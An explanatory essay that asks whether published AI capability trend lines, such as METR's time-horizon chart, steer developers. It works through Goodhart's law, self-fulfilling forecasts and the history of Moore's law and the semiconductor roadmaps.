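# Do published trend lines of AI capability become targets for developers?

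## What it means for a trend line to become a target

A trend line of AI capability plots some measure of what AI systems can do against time, and usually extends the curve into the future. Research groups, companies and journalists publish many of them. Some plot the best score so far on a standard test, others plot the computing power used in training, and a few combine dozens of tests into one index. Their makers mostly intend them as descriptions, but the companies whose progress they describe can read them too, as can those companies' investors and customers.

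The most widely discussed curve comes from METR, a non-profit research institute that tests AI models. It plots each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a repost of a Sky News report, gave the doubling time as roughly seven months, with signs of a speed-up. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

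A trend line becomes a target when developers act to improve their results on the measure in ways they would not have chosen had nobody published the line. Suppose a published line gives a developer a fair idea of what its rivals' models should be able to do by next summer, and its own new model comes out then and falls exactly on the line. The line was a target if the developer noticed a year earlier that it was going to fall short and raised money to catch up, but not if it only did the research it would have done anyway.

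### How developers train and test models

Most of the models on these charts are language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it better predicts each next fragment of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text held back from training. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, so lower is better. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this model's perplexity is 2.

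Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The method works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* article, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. It describes the method as harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction.

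A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes the classic recipe, in which the data is split into a training set and a test set, model builders use the training set however they like, and the results are ranked on the test set. The public ranking is called a leaderboard, though some leaderboards rank models by users' votes instead. In MNIST, a famous benchmark, programs identify handwritten digits in small grey images. Current methods get about 99.87% of them right, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), and researchers consider the benchmark solved.

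People want a score to estimate how a model would do on new items of the same kind. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, for a score to do this, the test items must be independent of the model, they must be independent samples from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Publication threatens the first condition, because a developer who knows what is on a test can train for it. To conclude from a model's high score on a set of programming tasks that it programs well, a reader needs further assumptions about how well the tasks represent the skill.

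### The claim in four premises

Anyone who holds that a trend line has become a target is committed to four premises:

1. Many people watch the curve, developers among them.
2. Money, staff or reputation depend on where a developer's models fall on it.
3. Developers can move it.
4. Developers act differently because somebody published it.

The first premise is easy to grant for METR's chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting screenshots of it, and quotes an engineer at Google DeepMind who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal." The second premise has less support, since Coast FM mentions markets moving on small changes in AI assessments only in passing and without an example.

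The third seems to hold. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks behind the chart come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear success criteria that a program can check. Reinforcement learning is well suited to such tasks, so it gives developers a good way to raise their models' time horizons.

None of this establishes the fourth premise. A company that sells a coding assistant earns more when the assistant codes better, and its own researchers work faster with a better one, so it would train models for long software tasks even if METR had never existed. Ease of training is another reason to focus on these tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* documents a speed-up in several measures of capability but cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to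 verify. One would expect such an uneven pattern equally if developers were chasing published scores or if they were doing whatever their training methods made easy.

The fourth premise can fail in other ways. A developer that already spends all the money it can raise on chips and training has none left to speed up with, even if it wants to follow the trend line. Another may guide its work by private tests, which it can run on unfinished models long before outside evaluators see them. Causation may also run the other way, since a steep trend line attracts attention. Rapid improvement on a famous measure is therefore weak evidence that its fame contributed to the improvement.

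### Four effects of publication

If developers do respond to a curve, they can respond in quite different ways, with different consequences for anyone who relies on it.

Steering pace means spending money or scheduling work to keep up with a published curve. A laboratory might start a training run three months early, and pay more for chips to do it, because its next model would otherwise fall below the line. The usual precedent is the semiconductor industry under Moore's law, the expectation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals.

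A published trend line can steer the direction of development, meaning that developers work on the abilities it measures at the expense of others. For example, a laboratory might move ten engineers from improving its model's legal drafting to improving its programming because investors ask about a chart that measures only programming. The model would really get better at programming, but it would be less useful to lawyers than it would otherwise have been.

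Preparation is training that raises the score on one kind of test more than it raises the ability the test is meant to measure, so part of the gain is illusory. For example, if every task in a benchmark consists of a bug report in a certain layout and a fixed set of automatic checks, a developer can generate thousands of practice problems in that layout. A model trained on them will learn some programming, but it will also learn the layout, which raises its benchmark score and helps little with anything else.

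Selective reporting means publishing the best of several models, settings or tests, so that the public figure overstates typical performance. It requires no extra training. Singh and colleagues investigated Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between two anonymous answers, and found that some providers privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the best one (cited in Landgrebe and Smith, 2026, *Why machines will still not rule the world*).

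All four differ from wanting the ability the curve measures for reasons unrelated to the curve. One can tell the difference by asking what the developer would have done without the chart. Two laboratories might each double their programming teams, one because customers complained about bugs and the other because its board had seen the chart. Only the second has treated the curve as a target, although the two look the same from outside.

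Preparation and selective reporting are somewhat easier to diagnose, because a developer that wanted only the ability would gain nothing from raising the score without improving the ability. But they show only that someone cared about the score. A developer might prepare for a benchmark because one large customer uses it to choose suppliers, without considering the trend line.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

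Discussions of this subject nearly always invoke Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about money. In the early 1970s economists had found fairly stable statistical relationships between the quantity of money in an economy and variables such as incomes and interest rates. If such a relationship held, a central bank could set a target for the growth of one measure of money and expect spending to follow. Many of the relationships had broken down by July 1975, when Charles Goodhart, a British economist who spent many years advising the Bank of England, made his remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the original wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it for control purposes.

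Steele illustrates the point with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April may predict weddings in June and births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings. The correlation was real, but it depended on nobody trying to use it to control births. In the monetary case, the Cambridge mathematician McIntyre (2000) quotes an explanation that rests partly on how easily financial institutions can devise new types of assets, so that money moves into forms outside the official measure.

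In his own account, which *Goodhart's Law* (2018) reproduces, Goodhart allowed that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed the relationships anyway. But he was struck that they broke down most severely for whichever measure of money a country had chosen as its target. This argument is better than the slogan that came out of it, because oil prices could disturb every measure of money but don't obviously explain why the targeted ones fared worst. Ideally, we would have the same comparison of targeted with untargeted measures for AI.

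The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a parallel claim about social statistics at about the same time. ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction* quotes him as saying that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures," and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. In one of Campbell's cases, outside contractors in Texarkana who were paid according to pupils' gains on an achievement test taught the children the answers to particular questions on it. The damage he describes to the indicator corresponds fairly well to preparation, and the damage to the activity being measured corresponds fairly well to steering of direction.

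The version most people quote today is later and broader. In 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. She was writing about the auditing of British universities and drew on work by Keith Hoskin. Her statement is too strong because it rules out a target that stays informative. It also combines mechanisms that need separate treatment. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue that the term "Goodhart's law" covers several distinct ways optimizing a metric can go wrong.

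### Self-fulfilling forecasts

Steering of pace has more in common with the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy than with Goodhart's law, which fits it badly. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), Merton imagined a sound bank in 1932 that fails because its depositors believe a rumor that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their savings. He contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which have no influence on its orbit. He also mentioned the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes behavior in a way that prevents it from coming true.

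Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the outset. Technology forecasts require a looser definition, in which a forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the outcome more likely, whether or not the outcome would have happened anyway. Other scholars have renamed the idea several times, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" among the variants.

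In Merton's story, the measurement stays accurate. An accountant who counted the cash in the vault each evening would have got the right answer on every day of the run. Likewise, if a laboratory buys more chips to stay on a curve and its models improve as a result, the curve still measures their ability correctly, although its publication has changed how fast that ability grows. Preparation makes the measure itself inaccurate. Both can happen at once, when a laboratory under pressure to keep up buys more chips and also drills its models on the test.

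### An accounting of the published score

A simple sum keeps the pieces apart:

published score = capability + preparation + reporting advantage

Capability here means the points a typical version of the model would earn on a test of the same skill that nobody had prepared it for. Preparation means the points added by training for the particular test, and the reporting advantage means the points the developer gains by publishing its best result instead of a typical one.

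Suppose a model family's published score on a well-known benchmark rises by 15 points in a year, with 4 points coming from improved capability, 8 from preparation for the test and 3 from selective reporting. An outside group then gives the old and new models a fresh, unpublicized test of the same skill, with the same scale and difficulty, and reports typical runs. The new models score 4 points higher than the old ones, so someone who took the published scores at face value would have overestimated the year's progress nearly fourfold.

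School testing offers a parallel. Some American states have reported dramatic gains on the tests they use to hold schools accountable, but ASCD observes that these gains do not appear to carry over to lower-stakes tests.

The sum is a simplification. Near the top of a scale, a score can't rise by the full total of the terms, and training for a test usually also teaches some of the real skill, which belongs under capability. The figures in the example are also changes over a year. If a developer prepared just as heavily in both years, both scores would be inflated, but preparation would contribute little to the rise between them.

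The sum has no separate terms for steering of pace and steering of direction, because both work by changing capability. If one of the 4 points of capability came from chips that the laboratory bought to keep up with the curve, the fresh test would count that point like any other. The fresh test would not detect steering of direction either, which would appear only on a test of a neglected skill, such as the legal drafting that lost its ten engineers.

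### Evidence for the fourth premise

The most direct evidence that publication changes behavior would come from developers' internal plans. A budget memo that based a release date on a public curve and requested money to meet it would nearly settle the question for that company. Outsiders rarely see such documents, and they may be unable to share the internal evidence they do see. Anthropic gave METR a high degree of access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

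Comparison with unpublicized measures is more practical, and it is the natural way to detect preparation and selective reporting, but a second measure of the same skill is hard to find. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Preparation could explain some of this gap. But work inside a company is messier and harder to score than a benchmark task, so a model that had not been prepared for the benchmarks would probably show a gap too.

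Researchers can also compare hiring, purchases of training data, release dates and the measured skill before and after a curve appears. The main danger is mistaking coincidence for influence. Epoch AI dates the acceleration it found to about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, before METR introduced its chart in March 2025. Someone who looked only at the year after the chart appeared would see rapid progress in programming and might credit the chart.

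The remaining evidence is testimony from people inside the companies. Much of it, like the DeepMind engineer's remark, shows only that they watch the curves. Testimony bears on the fourth premise when it names a decision and what the company would otherwise have chosen. It also deserves more weight when it is awkward for the speaker, since a developer has good reason to deny preparing for a test but less reason to deny wanting to keep up with its rivals.

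## Moore's law and the semiconductor roadmaps

People often cite Moore's law as proof that a published forecast can bring about the progress it describes. The forecast dates from 1965, and in the 1990s chip makers published formal plans based on it, a kind of document that outsiders rarely see for AI. The industry's documents support the claim fairly well for the 1990s, but much more weakly for the first fifteen years or so.

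### What Moore plotted

An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many transistors and other electronic components on one piece of silicon. In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of the business. Moore based his prediction in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) on how much each component cost to make.

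Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost per component by spreading the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them. But a larger circuit is also more likely to contain a defect, and past a certain size manufacturers throw away so many faulty chips that the cost per component rises again. So at any given time, there is a number of components per chip at which each component costs the least. According to Moore's *1995 SPIE Speech*, that number was about ten in 1962. By 1965 it was 50, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much as in 1965.

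The cheapest number had roughly doubled every year. The Computer History Museum's *1965* records that Moore drew his line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964, in an internal Fairchild paper that became the article. He extended it to 1975 and got 65,000 components. (Sixteen doublings from a single transistor in 1959 give 65,536.)

The forecast depended on manufacturers producing more chips without defects, not on smaller components. They could already place transistors two-thousandths of an inch apart, close enough to fit 65,000 in about a quarter of a square inch. Moore thought they would reduce defects as soon as it was profitable. He was also promoting a product that his employer sold. Decades later he told a reporter, in a story the Sun Journal carried, that "the accuracy of the plot was not my principal objective." He had wanted to persuade people that integrated circuits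 would make electronics much cheaper.

By 1975 the industry had roughly kept to the line. Moore had co-founded Intel in the meantime, and he told an engineering conference that year where the growth had come from. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the increase since 1959 into three factors:

65,000 ≈ 20 × 32 × 100

Chip area had grown by a factor of 20, and finer lines had let manufacturers fit 32 times as many components into the same area. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called cleverness, chiefly designs that wasted less of the silicon. He expected area and line width to keep improving at the same rates. But he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, because a new type of memory, the charge-coupled device (CCD), already packed its components almost as tightly as possible. Larger chips and finer lines alone would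 double the number of components about every 21 months. Moore forecast that by the end of the decade the pace would slow to a doubling roughly every two years.

### Moore and Mead on self-fulfillment

By the 1990s Moore was saying that the industry kept to the curve partly because everyone expected it to. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "MOORE'S LAW"*, quotes him as calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy," since any company that left the curve would fall behind. Schaller dates the remark to 1996, and it may come from a book chapter by Moore listed in the bibliography or from Schaller's interview with him that June. Moore said much the same in a September 1997 Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore*: "People know they have to stay on that curve to remain competitive."

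Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who coined the term "Moore's law," said in *How Things Really Work*, a lecture he gave with the computer designer Gordon Bell, that Moore "gave us permission to believe that it would keep going." Some engineers, Mead among them, then calculated that it could, and their results gave others the confidence to plan for another generation or two before they knew how to build them. Caltech's *Selected Talks* dates the recording to July 1992, and Schaller transcribes part of it.

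Moore and Mead both speak from firsthand experience, but neither names a decision that a company would have made differently without the curve. Moore mostly explains why companies kept up with one another, and fear of competitors could have driven that without a published chart. Mead comes closer to describing an effect of publication, because he says engineers started work that they would otherwise have thought impossible, but he was recalling the mood of a profession two decades later.

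### Several laws under one name

In 2006 Ethan Mollick, then a doctoral student at the MIT Sloan School of Management, tried to explain how Moore's forecast became self-fulfilling. He first challenged its reputation for accuracy, arguing that "Moore's law" is a series of different laws, each of which fitted the industry for a while before another replaced it. Moore's 1965 version was about the economics of production, and his 1975 version was about technical improvements such as finer lines. Later writers applied the name to memory chips, then to processor speed.

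The doubling time moved as well. The economist Kenneth Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, traces the popular figure of 18 months to the record of memory chips, whose capacity quadrupled about every three years. Moore told Scientific American that he had never said 18 months. These differences sound small but compound quickly:

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth over 20 years |
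|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on a chip at the lowest cost per component | 12 months | about 1,000,000-fold |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 24 months | about 1,000-fold |
| Popular version | Components on a chip, in practice a memory chip | 18 months | about 10,000-fold |
| Mollick's estimate | Transistors per square millimeter of memory chip | 26 months | about 600-fold |

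"Moore's law" was a loose target for the industry, at least until people agreed on a version, because either 600-fold or 10,000-fold growth would have satisfied it.

Moore also chose which chips to plot. His 1975 graph has a few points from the early 1960s and a cluster from the early 1970s, but none for 1965 to 1968. In 1979 he explained that hardly any chip from those years had come close to the complexity then possible. Factories had improved faster than designers could find uses for the extra components. Leaving those chips off made sense on a graph of what the industry could produce. But in 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, used the same data in *Science* and *Scientific American* without explaining the selection, and readers could easily take it to show twenty years of unbroken growth in the chips on sale. This was selective reporting, though perhaps not deliberate. Mollick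 thought the missing chips would fall below the line, but he couldn't find their exact component counts and relied on Moore's explanation.

Moore's forecasts also drew on inside knowledge, and he reckoned that his position gave him a year or two's advantage over most people. He based the last point in his 1965 article on a product that Fairchild was still developing, and his 1975 forecast of a slowdown on CCD memories he expected on the market within a few years. Those memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, so the slowdown came almost at once. Chips ended up with fewer components than Moore had forecast, although he had the new slope about right.

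Moore told Mollick, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around" the 1975 forecast. This statement deserves more weight than his remarks about self-fulfilling prophecy, because he had little to gain by playing down his own influence. If his memory was right, publishing the forecast can't explain much of the progress of the 1970s.

Mollick plotted the transistor density of 43 memory chips from five generations, released between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. An exponential curve with a doubling time of about 26 months accounted for 76% of the variation. This is slower than the popular figure of 18 months, largely because the chips were also getting bigger, so density grew more slowly than the number of transistors per chip. Flamm estimates that each new generation of memory chip had four times the capacity and about 1.4 times the area, which implies that density doubled about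 every 24 months.

Steady progress from any cause would produce a good fit, so the fit doesn't show that anyone was following the curve. Mollick also points out that people attached the name "Moore's law" to the 26-month pace after the fact. He was more interested in how long the pace lasted. Earlier versions had each held for less than a decade, but this one had held for nearly two decades, and he looked for a change in the industry that could explain the difference.

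### How the pace became binding

Until the late 1970s, chip companies made many kinds of products using at least eleven competing families of circuit design, and few companies made compatible versions of any one chip. If those few had problems, the whole generation of chips came out late, and none of them fell far behind the others. Mollick argues that standardization and foreign competition ended this freedom to be late.

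Manufacturers settled on one family of circuits, MOS, and kept refining the same optical process for printing them. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of computers, became their largest market. A DRAM chip is fairly simple to design because it is a grid of identical cells. Buyers treated different companies' chips as largely interchangeable and chose mainly on price.

Profits then depended largely on timing. The cost of making a memory chip fell quickly as a factory produced more, so the first company to sell a new generation could cut its prices before rivals arrived. A latecomer started with high costs and had to match prices that the early producers had already cut.

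Japanese companies entered this market in the late 1970s. From 1976 to 1979 their government ran a joint research program with Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Mitsubishi. It paid about $250 million, or 40% of the cost. The program concentrated on production methods, which suited a market for standard products.

The 64K chip stored about 64,000 bits, four times as many as the 16K chip before it. Most American companies tried to use it to get a head start on the 256K generation. They adopted new designs and production techniques that they expected to need later, met unforeseen problems and finished late. The Japanese companies improved their 16K designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept pace only by redesigning their chips quickly at enormous cost. By 1983 Japanese companies held three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

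A company could therefore lose by aiming too far ahead or by moving too slowly. Mollick concludes that competition between countries held the industry to its pace, because if companies in one country delayed, companies elsewhere could take their customers.

This account convincingly explains why one pace prevailed, but publication plays only a small part in it. The American companies lost to chips their rivals were selling, and they would have lost just as badly if Moore had never written his article. Moore thought the pattern helped the newcomers. Once Japanese companies understood how DRAM progressed, he told Scientific American, they "could multiply by four as well as any of us." But anyone could have worked out the fourfold pattern from the 1K, 4K and 16K chips already on the market. A published trend line might have made the companies more confident that the next step would follow on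 time, but nobody has shown how much that mattered.

### The law as a management tool

The historian Christophe Lécuyer (2020) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore designed the law as a tool for managing research at Fairchild and Intel, selling their chips and outcompeting other companies. To keep pace with the law, Intel needed other companies to develop the materials and machines for each new generation of chips. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry, and they later established the roadmaps that set its schedule.

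If this is right, the curve was partly a company's plan for its own products and partly an appeal to its suppliers. Moore could make his forecast come true, unlike METR, which publishes the time-horizon chart but builds none of the models on it. A forecaster who helps run a leading company can be accurate because he knows its plans and can direct its spending, even if the forecast doesn't change what other readers do.

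Lécuyer's account is hard to reconcile with Moore's remark that nobody planned around the 1975 version. Moore may have meant other companies, or he may have been modest. Lécuyer drew on Moore's papers and interviews with Intel managers as well as Moore's published recollections, which is a reason to prefer Lécuyer's account of what happened inside the company. Neither account gives much reason to think that outsiders were following the curve before the late 1970s.

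By the 1990s, Moore's law had certainly become a target for developers. Schaller quotes the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who said in 1995 that managers had come to tell industrial researchers to double the performance of the company's microprocessors within 18 months or lose their jobs, rather than asking them to find something new. Odlyzko was presumably exaggerating, but the instruction he described would steer the direction of research as well as its pace, since it would leave researchers little time for anything else.

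### How the roadmaps worked

American chip makers responded to their losses by forming SEMATECH, a research consortium for manufacturing technology, in 1987. The Defense Department agreed to pay half of the consortium's $200 million annual budget. *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004), by SEMATECH staff members Spencer and Seidel, describes how the consortium's planning grew into a schedule for the whole industry.

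In an early attempt in 1991, a government advisory committee brought nearly 100 people together to ask whether the industry could have a 0.12-micrometer manufacturing process ready by 2000, about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. (A micrometer is a thousandth of a millimeter.) The participants drew up a plan for doing so. Many in the industry agreed that the technology could move faster but doubted that the extra speed would pay for itself.

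The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, took over the work and put Moore in charge of its technology committee. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas to write the first national roadmap, with Moore as general chair. Eleven working groups covered subjects such as lithography (the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light), packaging and factory design. They looked fifteen years ahead, and each row of their main table followed one property of chips through six generations. Four of the rows read:

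| | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature (micrometers) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| DRAM capacity (megabits) | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| DRAM chip area (square millimeters) | 132 | 200 | 320 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Processing cost per square centimeter | $4.00 | $3.90 | $3.80 | $3.70 | $3.60 | $3.50 |

The working groups then turned these figures into requirements for each part of the production line. They also divided the processing cost, allotting 35% to lithography, 25% to metal layers and etching, and smaller shares to the other steps. A company that made etching equipment could look up what its machines would have to do in 1998 and roughly what its customers could afford.

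Almost 300 people met in Colorado to work on the 1994 roadmap. The organizers took Moore's law as a central assumption, which they stated as a fourfold increase in complexity every three years. Many experts objected that the industry couldn't keep this up. But according to Spencer and Seidel, the participants couldn't agree on how much slowing to expect, so the organizers kept the old rate.

The roadmaps also affected what organizations did. The 1992 working groups concluded that the industry was investing too little in design, testing and packaging compared with fabrication, which helped persuade SEMATECH's board to start projects in those areas in 1993. SEMATECH adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan, and the federal government used it to help choose which semiconductor research to fund. Spencer and Seidel had helped run the process and had reason to stress its importance, but they name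 specific decisions it affected, which Moore and Mead did not.

Equipment makers especially needed a common date. A new generation of chips requires new lithography machines, light-sensitive coatings, etching tools and measuring instruments at about the same time. Lithography machines take so long to develop that in the late 1980s SEMATECH's planners were already worrying about decisions for 1993.

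Suppose one company makes the lithography machine and another makes the coating, and neither can sell its product until both are ready. If the machine maker expects the coating in three years, it gains nothing by finishing in two, and the coating maker reasons the same way about the machine. Each would work to a two-year schedule if it trusted the other to do so. A date that both companies have seen and believe can move them to the faster schedule, even if the technology and the customers stay the same.

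Flamm sees an informal version of this in the 1980s. Companies planned around Moore's law because they believed their competitors would, even though a slower schedule might have been more profitable if everyone had followed it. The roadmaps made those expectations explicit.

The roadmap soon became international. In the National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, Robert Doering of Texas Instruments describes how the American organizers admitted foreign companies as observers in 1998 and as full participants in 1999. Working groups from the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then wrote the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. The American group had about 200 members, almost half from chip makers and about 30% from suppliers.

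The last edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, dated 2015, came out in 2016. By then only a handful of companies still made the most advanced chips. The IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, launched a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which also covers the computers and networks that use the chips.

### From three years to two

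New manufacturing generations had typically arrived every three years, but the interval shortened to two during the roadmap years. The 1994 roadmap projected that the three-year cycle would continue, but manufacturers introduced the 0.25-micrometer generation a year ahead of the roadmap's date. The 1997 edition then scheduled the next generation after only two years. The 1999 international roadmap called for a return to a slower cycle, but manufacturers introduced the 0.13-micrometer generation in 2001, two years after its predecessor.

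The roadmap could have contributed to the speed-up. SEMATECH's 1992 plan had made faster chip generations a goal, and Flamm suggests that a group of major chip makers could persuade suppliers that the cycle was about to shorten simply by announcing it. He adds that it may be impossible to separate the announcement's effect from that of the coordinated research. Korean producers had also become major competitors by then, and Taiwanese ones were catching up, so American companies had good reason to move faster anyway.

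Chip makers moved faster than the schedules in both the 1994 and 1999 roadmaps. If they had simply followed them, they would have stayed on a three-year cycle under the first and slowed down under the second. A chip maker that knows when its rivals plan to introduce a new generation has a reason to be ready a little earlier, and if several companies reason this way, the published date becomes the latest acceptable one. This would make a roadmap better at preventing delay than at holding companies back. Two missed forecasts are not much evidence, but they count against the view that the industry simply followed the roadmap.

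Flamm also worked out what a faster cycle was worth to buyers. His starting point is a simple identity:

cost per component = (processing cost per unit of area × chip area) / components per chip

If the processing cost stays constant and each generation has four times as many components on twice the area, the cost per component halves with each generation. This is an annual decline of 21% on a three-year cycle and 29% on a two-year one. If designers also save as much space as they historically did on memory chips, the annual declines become 30% and 41%.

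If the published schedule brought about any part of these gains, it influenced the pace of progress. But prices of memory chips and microprocessors fell by more than 60% a year in the late 1990s, faster than these gains alone would explain. Flamm attributes the difference to temporary causes such as fierce competition and swings in demand. Even if the roadmap had a large influence, much of that decade's fall in prices had other causes.

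### Rival explanations

Physics made the pace of Moore's law possible. Shrinking transistors lets manufacturers fit more of them on a chip, and Caltech's *A Crucial Moment in Technological History* credits Mead and his students with showing that smaller transistors also run faster and use less power. The Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips presents the argument that exponential cost reduction is inherent in the technology, and cites similar progress in solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing. On this view, Soviet engineers with no contact with the West would also have reduced costs exponentially, though perhaps at a different pace.

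That last qualification is compatible with much of the claim at issue, which is that Moore's article affected how quickly companies made transistors smaller, not that it made small transistors work well. The laws of physics allow a new generation every two years or every four, and companies choose how much to spend on getting there. Physics does explain why so much spending paid off for so long, and a published curve for a less promising technology would presumably not have led to the same sustained progress.

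Computer buyers also wanted more memory and faster processors, partly because software kept growing. Schaller cites Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft, who counted the lines of code in his company's products. Basic grew from 4,000 lines in 1975 to about half a million 20 years later, and Word grew from 27,000 lines in 1982 to about two million. Myhrvold said that software had grown faster than Moore's law, but his figures imply that Basic doubled about every 34 months and Word about every 25, both slower than the 18 months in the popular version of the law.

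Schaller suspects that expectations also played a part. In his account, programmers who trusted the curve could write software for computers that didn't exist yet, and that software then gave people a reason to buy the new computers. He admits he had not tested this idea. If it is right, publishing the curve changed what customers did, and chip makers only had to respond to their orders.

Competition is the alternative explanation that is hardest to separate from the effect of publication. The 64K episode shows that competition could hurt a late company even without a published chart. Yet a company that starts work several years before a product goes on sale has to guess what its rivals will offer by then. It can learn something from their current products, recruits, and suppliers. A curve that everyone trusts gives companies a shared estimate, and the roadmap added a date that a company's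 rivals had helped to choose. Competition gave companies a reason to keep up, and the published curve probably made it easier for them to know what that would require.

Keeping up also became much more expensive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the research effort behind Moore's law from 1971 to 2014. They added up the research spending of chip companies and equipment makers and divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives an effective number of researchers. They then used the relation

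growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity on this measure therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its starting level, a decline of nearly 7% a year. Taken literally, this implies that a workforce of the 1971 size would have achieved growth of only about 2% a year by 2014. That probably overstates the slowdown, because researchers in a larger workforce duplicate some of each other's work. The inflation-adjusted cost of a new factory also rose, from $14 million in 1966 to $1.5 billion in 1995 by Schaller's figures.

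This is what one would expect if the industry was working to hold a pace. The steady trend depended on companies increasing their efforts every year, much as Moore said in 1997. But Bloom and colleagues didn't ask why companies spent the money. Chip sales also grew enormously, and a growing industry can afford more research whether or not it is trying to follow a trend line. Their result rules out the idea that the curve continued by itself, but companies could have been spending for profit, to meet the published target, or both.

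### Node names and clock speed

Two of the industry's familiar numbers gradually lost the meaning that had made them useful. Engineers call each manufacturing generation a node and name it after a length, which by the late 1990s they gave in nanometers (thousandths of a micrometer). The roadmap tied this length to the half-pitch of the metal wiring, which is half the distance between a point on one wire and the same point on the next. A new generation typically reduced lengths by about 30%, so a component took up about half its former area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

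By 2001 a single feature size could no longer describe a chip. In the National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, Doering put feature size at about 130 nanometers for wiring and 70 nanometers for transistors. Manufacturers had learned to make the gate, the part that switches a transistor on and off, shorter than anything they could print directly. Doering recommended judging progress by the density of circuits and the variety of functions on a chip.

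Companies nevertheless kept the old sequence of names, with each number about 0.7 times the last. The "7-nanometer" chips that manufacturers began selling in 2018 were denser than the previous generation, but their gates repeated at intervals of more than 50 nanometers, and the 7 did not correspond to the size of any particular part. A company that named its new process after an actual length would have seemed to be behind its competitors, so companies kept using the names as labels for generations. Plotting node names against time would therefore give a smooth curve that reflects marketing decisions.

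Clock speed followed a different course, because it remained an accurate measurement of something that mattered less and less. A processor works in steps that an internal clock sets, and manufacturers advertised the number of steps per second in megahertz and later gigahertz. Schaller noticed in 1996 that people were already treating rising clock speeds as part of Moore's law. Buyers could compare them easily, but the amount of work a processor does also depends on how much it completes in each step:

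instructions per second = instructions per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

A 2-gigahertz processor that completes one instruction per cycle is slower than a 1.5-gigahertz processor that completes two. Intel designed the Pentium 4, released in 2000, to run at high clock speeds, which meant doing less in each cycle. Early versions ran some programs more slowly than the Pentium III, despite their faster clocks. Marketing was probably not the only cause, since Intel's engineers had technical reasons to expect that higher frequencies would continue to improve performance, but the design suited customers who compared processors by gigahertz.

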